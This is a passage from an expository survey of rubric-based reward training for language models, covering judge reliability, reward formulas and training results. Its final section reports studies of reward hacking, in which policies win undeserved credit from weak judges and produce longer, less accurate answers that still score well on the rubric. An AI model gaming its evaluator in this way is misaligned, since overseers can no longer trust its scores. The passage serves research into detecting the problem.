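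Judges are much less reliable on disputed cases. Pan and colleagues collected 1,452 cases on which four judges had disagreed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 56 percent on them, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8 percent, but it was one of the two models that had set the labels. Judges tended to do worst on criteria about topic scope, format, overall quality, task completion and keeping to a persona, most of which leave room for interpretation.

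In the research-plan study, the judges were stricter than the experts. The experts accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, and passed 73.8 percent of items for the untrained model's plans. A jury of three leading models passed only 14 to 32 percent for the same model on another set of research goals, depending on the field. But the jury had harsher instructions, which told it to fail an item for any of seven general faults, such as vagueness or needless cost. Even when the jury followed the experts' guidelines, its agreement with the experts was low, with a kappa of only 0.297.

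A judge's strictness also depends on its prompt. Goel and colleagues found that the smaller models they could run themselves judged plans too leniently until the prompt told them to list a plan's weaknesses first. The right level of strictness depends on how the plan will be used. A plan that only touches on an issue may be enough for a researcher who wants ideas to discuss, but may not be enough for one who will hand it to a student.

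People's verdicts also vary, so a judge's measured accuracy can depend on which human standard it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. In *Autorubric*, two rounds of labels for 50 items had a kappa of 0.87 on how natural a response was and 0.51 on whether its length was right. When people's labels differ as much as they did on length, a judge can't be expected to agree closely with them.

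### Long reports and coding sessions

Judging gets harder when the evidence is scattered through a long output. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (June 2026) tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 verdicts. Of these, 1,615 concerned research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, and 843 concerned records of coding sessions averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labeled every case and agreed on 90.4 percent (a kappa of 0.81) before the researchers resolved the differences.

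The best judge of the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent, and the best judge of the coding sessions, GPT-5.4, had 89.4 percent. The annotators' first labels scored 94.5 and 90.5 percent against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a trained annotator. Stronger models have appeared since. However, the researchers had removed criteria that were subjective, bundled several conditions together or couldn't be checked from the evidence. Rubrics generated for training aren't selected as carefully.

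The judges made two main kinds of error. The first is accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion. In one example, a coding assistant's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal a secret key or to mention that rule. When a user asks it to paste the key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The judge passes it on the criterion about not disclosing hidden instructions, because it was right to refuse. The second kind of error is adding a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording, which can happen even when the rubric is faithful.

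Peng and colleagues also tested common ways to improve or speed up judging on a fifth of the data. Checking several criteria in one call made little consistent difference for the reports, but every judge did worse on the coding sessions with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, because voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A prompt that required criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt tuned for one judge may not suit another.

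### Clearer wording and false consensus

Huynh and colleagues looked at which changes to a rubric increase judges' agreement with people. For essay grading, they added context and three scored sample essays to prompts that already used separate calls. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on every aspect of every essay task, for instance from 0.452 to 0.554 on word choice. But the same changes lowered Llama-3.1-70B's agreement on word choice from 0.547 to 0.507.

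On InFoBench, examples made almost no difference to the yes/no verdicts. The sample essays had answered the same question under the same rubric as the essay being graded, but each InFoBench request has its own checklist, so the examples had to come from other requests. Request-specific rubrics have the same problem, and solving it would require scored examples for every request.

Splitting the judgment into questions didn't guarantee closer agreement with people. GPT-4o's overall ratings from 1 to 5 had a tau of 0.536 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.464 for separate yes/no questions, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because they use different human scores. Judges agreed with people more when the human annotators agreed with each other, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from the task rather than the judge.

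A possible shortcut is to clarify the criteria on which judges disagree. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges, three of them Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which the judges had disagreed most, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way. The results below are for news summaries. Agreement among the judges is given as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

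| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

After the disputed criteria were rewritten, the judges clearly agreed more with each other, but no more with the experts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in tau ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim set in advance. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15 percent of its cases.

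The Lisbon example shows why. Suppose the judges disagree about whether lunch counts as a rest break. If an editor writes that it does, every judge will give the same verdict, but they will all be wrong if the requester meant a bench every half hour. The disagreement showed that the criterion was ambiguous, but not which reading was right. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find such criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean.

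Agreement among judges can still be informative when nobody has engineered it. On the human-labeled cases that Pan and colleagues used to choose their panel, when four judges all gave the same verdict, it matched the human label 96.6 percent of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority vote matched only 69.5 percent of the time.

A criterion's wording can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict even when its explanation is right. A response meets one of the medical criteria only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response that consisted entirely of such questions and correctly explained that it failed, but then marked the criterion as met. Criteria that describe a mistake to avoid probably carry the same risk, because a "yes" can mean either that the response made the mistake or that it passed.

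### Combining several judges

The three leading models that Peng and colleagues examined as judges made mostly different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16 percent on reports and 21 percent on coding sessions. This suggests that a panel of judges could correct many individual errors, but simply averaging their scores may not be enough.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with the same rubrics and five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training, so changing only the judge shifted the score by about as much as training with the weakest judge raised it. Training with the average of two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 when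 each of those judges was used separately.

The RaRE method handles uncertainty in two ways. First, it weights each judge by 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, while another splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so its weight is 0.5 and the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or 3.67, instead of the unweighted 3.5. Second, if the judges' ratings of a response differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical experiments), RaRE replaces that response's reward with the group average. Under GRPO, the response then does not affect the update.

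Dropping disputed responses raised the averaged pair's score from 0.307 to 0.347. For a different pair, weighting by confidence gave 0.330 on its own and 0.364 when combined with dropping disputed responses, the best result in the study. GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, also did the final scoring, but RaRE still came first when an unrelated model regraded the responses. On a set of difficult science questions, the gain over the best single judge, from 0.406 to 0.412, was not statistically significant.

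The medical results may also be fragile. In a smaller test, the score was 0.314 when RaRE dropped no responses, 0.273 when it dropped 2 percent, and 0.330 when it dropped 5 percent. Such large swings from small changes suggest that chance differences between training runs affected the scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also acknowledge that dropping disputed responses can discard cases in which only one judge has noticed a safety problem.

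### Correct verdicts on the wrong criterion

All of these agreement studies give people and judges the same criterion, so they can't detect a criterion that misreads the request. If a criterion requires a SQL converter to use the JSqlParser library when the request didn't, a judge that fails a working converter for not using it has applied the criterion correctly. Annotators checking that verdict would agree with it, even though it is wrong about what the requester wanted.

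Goel and colleagues asked their experts about the criteria as well as the verdicts, which is unusual. The experts rated 84 percent of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. For the other 16 percent, a more accurate judge would only train the policy more reliably to meet requirements the experts didn't consider necessary.

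## Turning verdicts into a reward and training on it

Checking one tour of Lisbon against four criteria produces four verdicts, but GRPO needs a single number for each response. The rule for combining the verdicts determines which failures reduce the reward most, and two reasonable rules can rank the same tours differently.

### Adding up the verdicts

Most systems use a normalized weighted sum, which is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Normalizing makes rewards comparable between requests whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it also makes an answer-key reward a special case, because a rubric whose only criterion is "matches the known answer" gives either 1 or 0.

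Suppose a Lisbon rubric has one criterion for each of their four labels, with the weights they used:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The route avoids steep hills and long staircases | Essential | 1.0 |
| The plan includes rest breaks | Important | 0.7 |
| The plan suggests somewhere for lunch | Optional | 0.3 |
| The plan avoids having more stops than fit into a day | Pitfall | 0.9 |

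The weights add up to 2.9. The policy writes four tours, and GRPO adjusts their rewards relative to the group:

| Tour | Weights earned | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with breaks, lunch and few stops | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Flat, with few stops but no breaks or lunch | 1.0 + 0.9 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Up to the castle, with breaks, lunch and few stops | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 0.655 | 0 |
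| Up to the castle, with few stops but no breaks or lunch | 0.9 | 0.310 | −1.41 |

The second tour is thin, but the parents could walk it and sit down when they like. They couldn't manage the third. Both earn 1.9 of the 2.9 points, which is also the group's average, so GRPO makes neither tour more or less likely. The tie is more harmful in a weaker group. If two tours score 0.655 and two score 0.310, both of the better ones get an adjusted reward of +1, and training reinforces the castle tour as strongly as the flat one.

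A response that fails an Essential criterion is supposed to be invalid, but a weighted sum still gives it credit for the other criteria. To guarantee that a tour with a long climb always scores lower than a flat one, the Essential weight would have to exceed the other three weights combined, which total 1.9. In longer rubrics, each criterion counts for even less. At the average length and mix of labels in the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues generated, one Essential criterion makes up about 18 percent of the total weight, so an answer could get a critical fact wrong and still score around 0.82.

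The fourth tour has another problem. It earns 0.310 only because it avoids a mistake, and a blank page would earn the same. *Autorubric* deals with this by giving mistakes negative weights and dividing by the positive weights only:

score = (weights of the criteria met − penalties for the mistakes made) / (sum of the positive weights)

It then clips the result to the range 0 to 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each mistake.

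In the Lisbon rubric the positive weights add up to 2.0, so a blank page now scores 0. A flat tour with breaks, lunch and far too many stops scores (2.0 − 0.9) / 2.0, or 0.55, compared with 0.69 under the first formula. But the limit at 0 creates new ties between bad responses. An overfull castle tour with rest breaks comes to −0.1, which the limit raises to 0, the same score as a blank page. The flat tour without breaks and the castle tour with them still tie at 0.5.

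Developers also have to check whether a pitfall describes making a mistake or avoiding it. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls as mistakes avoided, so that a "yes" earns the 0.9. But the pitfall in their bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake itself, failing to mention the risk of correcting too fast. A judge that read it literally would answer "yes" when the warning was missing, and the formula would reward the omission. If many pitfalls were worded this way, that could be another reason leaving them out made no difference to the trained policy.

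### Letting the judge decide the total

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a formula. The judge sees the request, the response and the whole rubric with its labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. A judge could reasonably give the castle tour a 2 because the parents can't climb, even if the rest of the tour is good. This version also needs one judge call per response instead of seven or eight.

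With a single rating, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria. Its only instructions are to consider them "holistically" and to rate a response lower if it violates several. Judges also give less accurate verdicts when they check a whole list at once. Even so, the single rating produced better policies overall than fixed weighted sums, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as potentially brittle. This may be because bad weights did more harm than the loss of accuracy, but the researchers didn't test the two effects separately.

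### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

In September 2026, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, proposed a way to separate responses that a weighted sum would tie. Item response theory comes from exam design. It treats each question as evidence about a student's ability, and the strength of the evidence depends on the question. Here the questions are criteria, and the ability is the quality of a response, z. The chance that a response passes a criterion is

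P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a sets how sharply the chance rises around that point.

The method has three steps:

1. A small network reads the request and each criterion and predicts a and b.
2. For each response, the method finds the z that best explains its whole pattern of passes and failures, starting from a bell-shaped assumption centered on 0. GRPO uses this z as the reward.
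3. After each training step, the new verdicts update the network, because a criterion that was hard for the policy last week may be easy now.

Passing one more criterion always raises z if the other verdicts stay the same. Passing a hard criterion raises z more than passing an easy one, and failing an easy criterion lowers it more than failing a hard one. If the curve were logistic, a common alternative, difficulty would not affect the ranking, and responses would rank exactly as under a weighted sum with learned weights.

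Suppose the starting assumption has a variance of 1, and the breaks, lunch and stops criteria all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. If the hills criterion is harder and more telling, with difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 2, the flat tour without breaks gets a z of 0.89 and the castle tour with breaks gets 0.79. In the group of four, their adjusted rewards become +0.19 and +0.05 instead of 0 and 0, which puts the flat tour, the better of the two, slightly ahead.

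But if the hills criterion has the same difficulty and discrimination as the others, the flat tour gets 0 and the castle tour 0.47, because the castle tour passes three criteria and the flat tour only two. The method ignores the assigned weights, so it can break a tie in favor of the tour the parents can't walk. Yazdani and colleagues explain that a weight sets how much a criterion should count, while their reward measures how much a verdict reveals about a quality that all the criteria share. That suits a physics question, where a response that gets the hard step right probably gets the rest right too. It suits the Lisbon request less well, because whether a route is flat has little to do with whether it includes lunch. They suggest that rubrics with real trade-offs may need several quality scales.

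The gains from training with the new reward varied across policies. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, ordinary GRPO raised the average share of criteria met on four datasets from 71.0 to 73.4 percent, and the new reward raised it to 75.1. For two other policies, the new reward did almost the same as ordinary GRPO, scoring 0.2 points lower with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain over ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-4B may partly reflect luck.

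The savings in judging may be more useful. Between 52 and 81 percent of criteria, depending on the data and policy, got the same verdict for every response in a group, so they couldn't change the ranking under a weighted sum. A criterion is most informative when its difficulty is close to the quality of the responses, and the method uses this to choose which criterion to check next. Checking only half of the criteria cut judge requests by 49 percent on the medical and science data. Averaged over all four datasets, the resulting policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion checked.

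### Requiring every criterion

A stricter rule gives a reward of 1 to a response that meets every criterion and 0 to all others. In the Lisbon group, the complete tour then gets an adjusted reward of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. This pushes the policy away from the castle tour with breaks and the flat tour without breaks equally hard. The rule also makes the lunch criterion compulsory, although it is labeled Optional.

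The rule also provides no training signal when no response in the group meets every criterion. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 80 percent of the time, independently, about 11 percent of its responses meet all ten, and about 40 percent of groups of eight contain no such response.

Despite these drawbacks, the strict rule did best when He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared three rewards. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta had already released, and tested it on 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics. The score is the share of responses that meet every criterion, averaged over three kinds of conversation:

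| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |
| Average of the two rules | 55.7 |
| All or nothing | 58.1 |

The benchmark is scored all-or-nothing, so the winning reward was the only one that matched what the benchmark measures. A benchmark that gave partial credit might have favored a different rule. The results also seem to contain a misprint, because the three category scores for the mixed reward average 52.8, not 55.7.

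He et al. suggest that partial credit lets in more noise from the judge's errors on single criteria. That can't be the whole explanation, since a strict reward depends on every verdict being right. With ten criteria and a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, a perfect response would get the full reward only about a third of the time, but a response that fails one criterion would get it only about 4 percent of the time. If undeserved credit harms training more than missing credit does, that could explain why the strict rule worked.

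A rubric can also make some criteria conditional on others, so that only the essential ones block the rest. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for assistants that use tools, such as search engines and booking systems, over several turns. GPT-5 writes a checklist for each turn of an existing conversation. Every item has a weight, a description of what counts as passing, and a list of other items that must be met first. In one example, the payments on a van exceed the user's 500-dollar target, and one item is for the assistant to suggest something cheaper instead of writing a caption for the van. That item earns credit only if the assistant has already met an earlier one. Some items are mandatory, and failing one ends the conversation, because the user's next message comes from the original conversation and might no longer make sense.

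The same idea would settle the Lisbon tie. If breaks and lunch counted only on a route without steep hills, the castle tour's score would fall from 0.655 to 0.310 and the flat tour's would stay the same. But the generator would have to identify which requirement the others depend on, and a wrong guess would remove credit a response deserved.

### Gains on tests that use rubrics

Most published gains from training on rubrics are higher scores on other rubrics. The policy may have become more useful, or it may only have learned what rubrics tend to contain.

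Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions. The policy wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini rated them against the generated rubric. Training ran for 300 steps on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. On HealthBench, the best rubric version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's direct rating without a rubric. Its lead was much smaller over a policy whose judge compared each response with a reference answer. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so the test didn't simply repeat the training criteria, but GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and testing.

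Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy on four general criteria, judging every answer on whether it was correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. This policy did worse than the policies trained with question-specific rubrics. The researchers explain that general criteria miss the requirements and common mistakes of a particular question.

The size of the benefit depended on the judge. In a separate comparison on medical data, they trained policies with four judges, with and without rubrics:

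| Judge in training | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest judge most, which makes sense if a weak model has trouble deciding for itself what matters. But the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, and there is no obvious reason for it to gain less than both the larger and the smaller one. Without error bars, it's hard to know how much of this pattern is noise. With GPT-4o-mini, the relative gain was about 10 percent, far below the headline 31 percent.

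*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used DPO instead of GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy wrote two responses to each request, and the one with the higher weighted average of item scores was labeled chosen and the other rejected. The researchers kept only the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item. Because this filter uses single items rather than the average, it could keep a pair such as a flat tour without breaks and a castle tour with breaks, which differ sharply on hills but have almost the same average. DPO would then treat the response with the slightly higher average as better, regardless of how small the gap was.

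Training with checklists raised the InFoBench score from 78.1 to 84.1 and added about four points on FollowBench. Both benchmarks break a request into separate requirements, as a checklist does. The researchers also trained policies on pairs chosen by two conventional reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. ArmoRM came close on InFoBench, with 83.5, but both lowered the FollowBench result, from 71.4 percent to 69.5 and 70.4. The same 72-billion-parameter judge lowered the results on both benchmarks when it scored responses without a checklist, so the gains probably came from the checklist itself and not just from the help of a larger model.

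The method worked less well on a model without instruction training. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, checklist training raised the FollowBench figure from 38.8 to 51.7 percent, but training the model to imitate WildChat responses raised it to 55.8 percent.

He and colleagues put more human work into their pipeline. They trained the rubric generator on thousands of expert rubrics, which raised its F1 score against the experts' criteria from 0.639 to 0.790 (a score of 1 means that no criterion is missing or extra). They also trained the judge on experts' verdicts, first by imitation and then with a reward for agreeing with the experts. This raised its F1 score against human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini. The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF therefore comes from the combination of a better generator, a better judge and a strict reward. On MultiChallenge,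 another test with a rubric for each conversation, the trained policy scored 40.3, up from 37.4.

*Autorubric* describes a much cheaper run, which trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 requests from the single-turn part of the same benchmark, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and the weighted score as the reward. The judging cost about 12 dollars. On 81 other requests, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, even though the reward gave partial credit. But the researchers had used those same 81 requests to pick the best of ten saved versions of the policy, which tends to exaggerate a gain. When a second judge scored new responses, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

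Goel and colleagues applied rubric rewards to research plans. They had a model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on 6,872 goals in machine learning. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model. It had an advantage over the policy because it could see the rubric and a reference plan. Like the jury that later graded the plans, it failed an item if the relevant part of the plan violated any of seven general guidelines. The reward was

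reward = share of items met − 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or badly formatted

so an overlong plan that met every item scored 0. Without this limit, plans had grown much longer in early experiments, since a longer plan touches on more items.

Using the same kind of rubric, the jury scored the trained policies higher than the starting model in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. The paper's summary reports a relative gain of 12 to 22 percent, while its results section reports 10 to 15 percent for the main comparison. A policy trained on medical goals also improved by 15 percent on machine learning goals, which suggests it learned something general about plans, or at least about how judges evaluate them.

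In smaller experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy, Goel and colleagues measured what each part of the reward contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring, and the figures are the percentage of rubric items met:

| Training | Items met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Goal-specific rubric only | 19.8% |
| Both | 29.7% |
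| Both, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 23.3% |

The general guidelines alone did about as well as the specific rubric, whereas general criteria were clearly weaker in the medical result. Perhaps this is because the seven guidelines came from known faults in model-written research ideas and were more demanding than "complete" or "concise". Imitation made the policy worse because the policy copied the style of the reference plans and began to miss even explicit requirements.

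Technical reports show that companies use rubric-like criteria for production models, but measuring the criteria's effect would require training the same model without them.

### Gains on other tests

Tests that don't use rubrics can show whether a policy has learned more than how to satisfy rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained on science rubrics beat the one trained on direct ratings by a relative margin of about 7 percent. Because the questions have answer keys, a policy can't score higher by mentioning more of the right topics. The gain is much smaller than on HealthBench, but the two benchmarks also cover different subjects, and the policies tested on them came from separate training runs.

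Scores on IFEval, where programs check the format of a response, improved little or not at all. Checklist training raised the average by 1.3 points, while training with the reward models or the judge without a checklist lowered it. Llama 4 Maverick went from 89.9 to 90.0 after the training that had added 6.7 points on AdvancedIF. It had little room to improve on such an easy test, so the small gain is weaker evidence about the method than it may seem.

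Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are closer to ordinary use. In both, a judge model compares the policy's response with another model's, without using a checklist. The adjusted columns below correct for the judge's preference for certain styles or for longer responses.

| Source of the DPO pairs | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
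| Judge without a checklist | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

Checklist training improved all four figures, but training with Skywork improved them more, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The checklist paper's title claim therefore holds for requests with explicit constraints but not for general ones. Perhaps a reward model trained on preferences picks up qualities that people and judges like but checklists rarely mention, such as a pleasant tone. No people took part in this comparison, so the reward model may equally have learned to please judge models.

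For tool use, Zhang and colleagues tested CM2 on three benchmarks that don't use its checklists. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter model the basics by training it to imitate 8,000 conversations. Then they trained it on 8,000 different, more complex conversations, either with more imitation or with GRPO and checklist rewards. Another small model simulated the responses of more than 5,000 tools, so that nobody had to build them, and also served as the judge.

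| Benchmark | More imitation | Checklist rewards |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4, conversations over several turns | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 |

These gains are large, and they can't come from the model learning the quirks of rubrics. But the experiment compared reinforcement learning only with imitation, not with reinforcement learning on a simpler reward, such as one overall judgment of each conversation. Some of the gain may therefore come from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the reward. The run was also expensive, taking 680 hours on 64 GPUs, although writing the checklists cost only about 10 cents per conversation.

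Zhang and colleagues also tried crediting each step or turn instead of giving one reward for the whole conversation. This made the policy improve faster at first, but training collapsed earlier. They think that random errors from the judge and simulator average out over a whole conversation, but that GRPO amplifies them when it compares single steps. Their final version therefore keeps the detailed checklist but adds up the results into one reward for the conversation.

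The strongest evidence from human evaluation comes from the research plans. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts compared each pair, and they preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time. All three agreed on 33 pairs and preferred the trained model's plan in 31 of them. Training raised the average rating from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where 8 means the plan has only minor mistakes and a student could mostly follow it.

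The experts' answers to more specific questions were less one-sided. They preferred the trained model's plan 77 percent of the time for meeting the requirements and 73 percent for soundness, but only 44 percent for clarity about how to carry it out and 36 percent for feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough but more complicated. The experts were judging plans for goals that a model had taken from other people's papers. Someone who had to carry out the plan on a small budget might have put more weight on feasibility.

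## What the policy learns to exploit, and changing the rubric in response

Goel and colleagues asked people to compare research plans and found that training had made the plans less feasible, which the reward had not reflected. A reward can rise because the answers have improved, because the judge has started to give undeserved credit, or because the rubric ignores whatever has become worse, and the reward alone doesn't show which has happened. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

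They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in the reward. On answers written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical verdicts and 76 percent of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

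### Credit the judge shouldn't give

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, meaning that the policy's answer had failed them at the previous check and now passed. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

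Suppose the latest Lisbon tour gains credit for rest breaks, with a weight of 0.7, and for lunch, with a weight of 0.3. If all three panel models accept the lunch but reject "take breaks as needed" as a rest break, the rate is 0.7. A credit counts toward the rate only if all three models reject it, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained on the medical requests with the weak judge, starting near 39 percent and rising by about 25 points.

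This rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because real improvements become rarer late in training, leaving false credits as a larger share of the total. The scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper puts this loss at 25 percent of the earlier gain, but its figures give 19 percent. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to it. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished well above its starting point, but roughly the second half of its training brought no benefit or did slight harm.

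The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using a score on which 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure, the strong judge was as good as the panel checking it, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved.

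Across the four main runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. In terms of the Lisbon tour, they would look like this:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 percent of cases): the criterion requires three rest stops and a reason for each, and the judge passes a plan that names the stops without giving reasons.
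- Credit for something unstated (34.6 percent): the criterion requires the plan to state that the route has no stairs, and the judge infers this from the choice of streets.
- Loose matching (29.4 percent): the criterion requires a route without steep hills, and the judge passes a plan because it discusses accessibility.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A rubric generator could prevent many errors of the first type by splitting compound criteria. The other two types can occur even when each criterion checks a single requirement.

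### A signal for when to stop

Asking three expensive models about every criterion at every check isn't practical in most training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, they show the policy a request together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, first with the rubric in view and then without it:

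gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the two averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to 0 means the policy, given only the request, has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write if it could read the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't help in deciding when to stop. However, the stopping point made little difference in these runs except to computing time. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percent in panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the training reward's peak.

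When the original model could read the rubric, the panel gave its medical answers a score of 0.75. Without the rubric, no version of the policy trained with the weak judge scored above 0.38. The model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, but it couldn't tell from the request what that would be. This is partly because a medical rubric gives away facts from the answer. Some criteria may also be things that the requester wouldn't have thought to ask for.

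The gap measures how closely the policy's answers approach what the rubric calls for. It can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it would also improve as the policy learned to meet the wrong criteria.

### A better judge with the same rubric

To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy that the strong judge had trained on medical requests and compared it with the original model on 500 requests. When the panel applied the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of them. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings from 1 to 7 show where the trained policy had gained and lost:

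| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The same could happen with the Lisbon tour. If the rubric requires rest breaks, lunch and short distances, a plan that includes them gets full marks even if it runs to six pages with a history of every café, or gives the wrong opening hours for three cafés.

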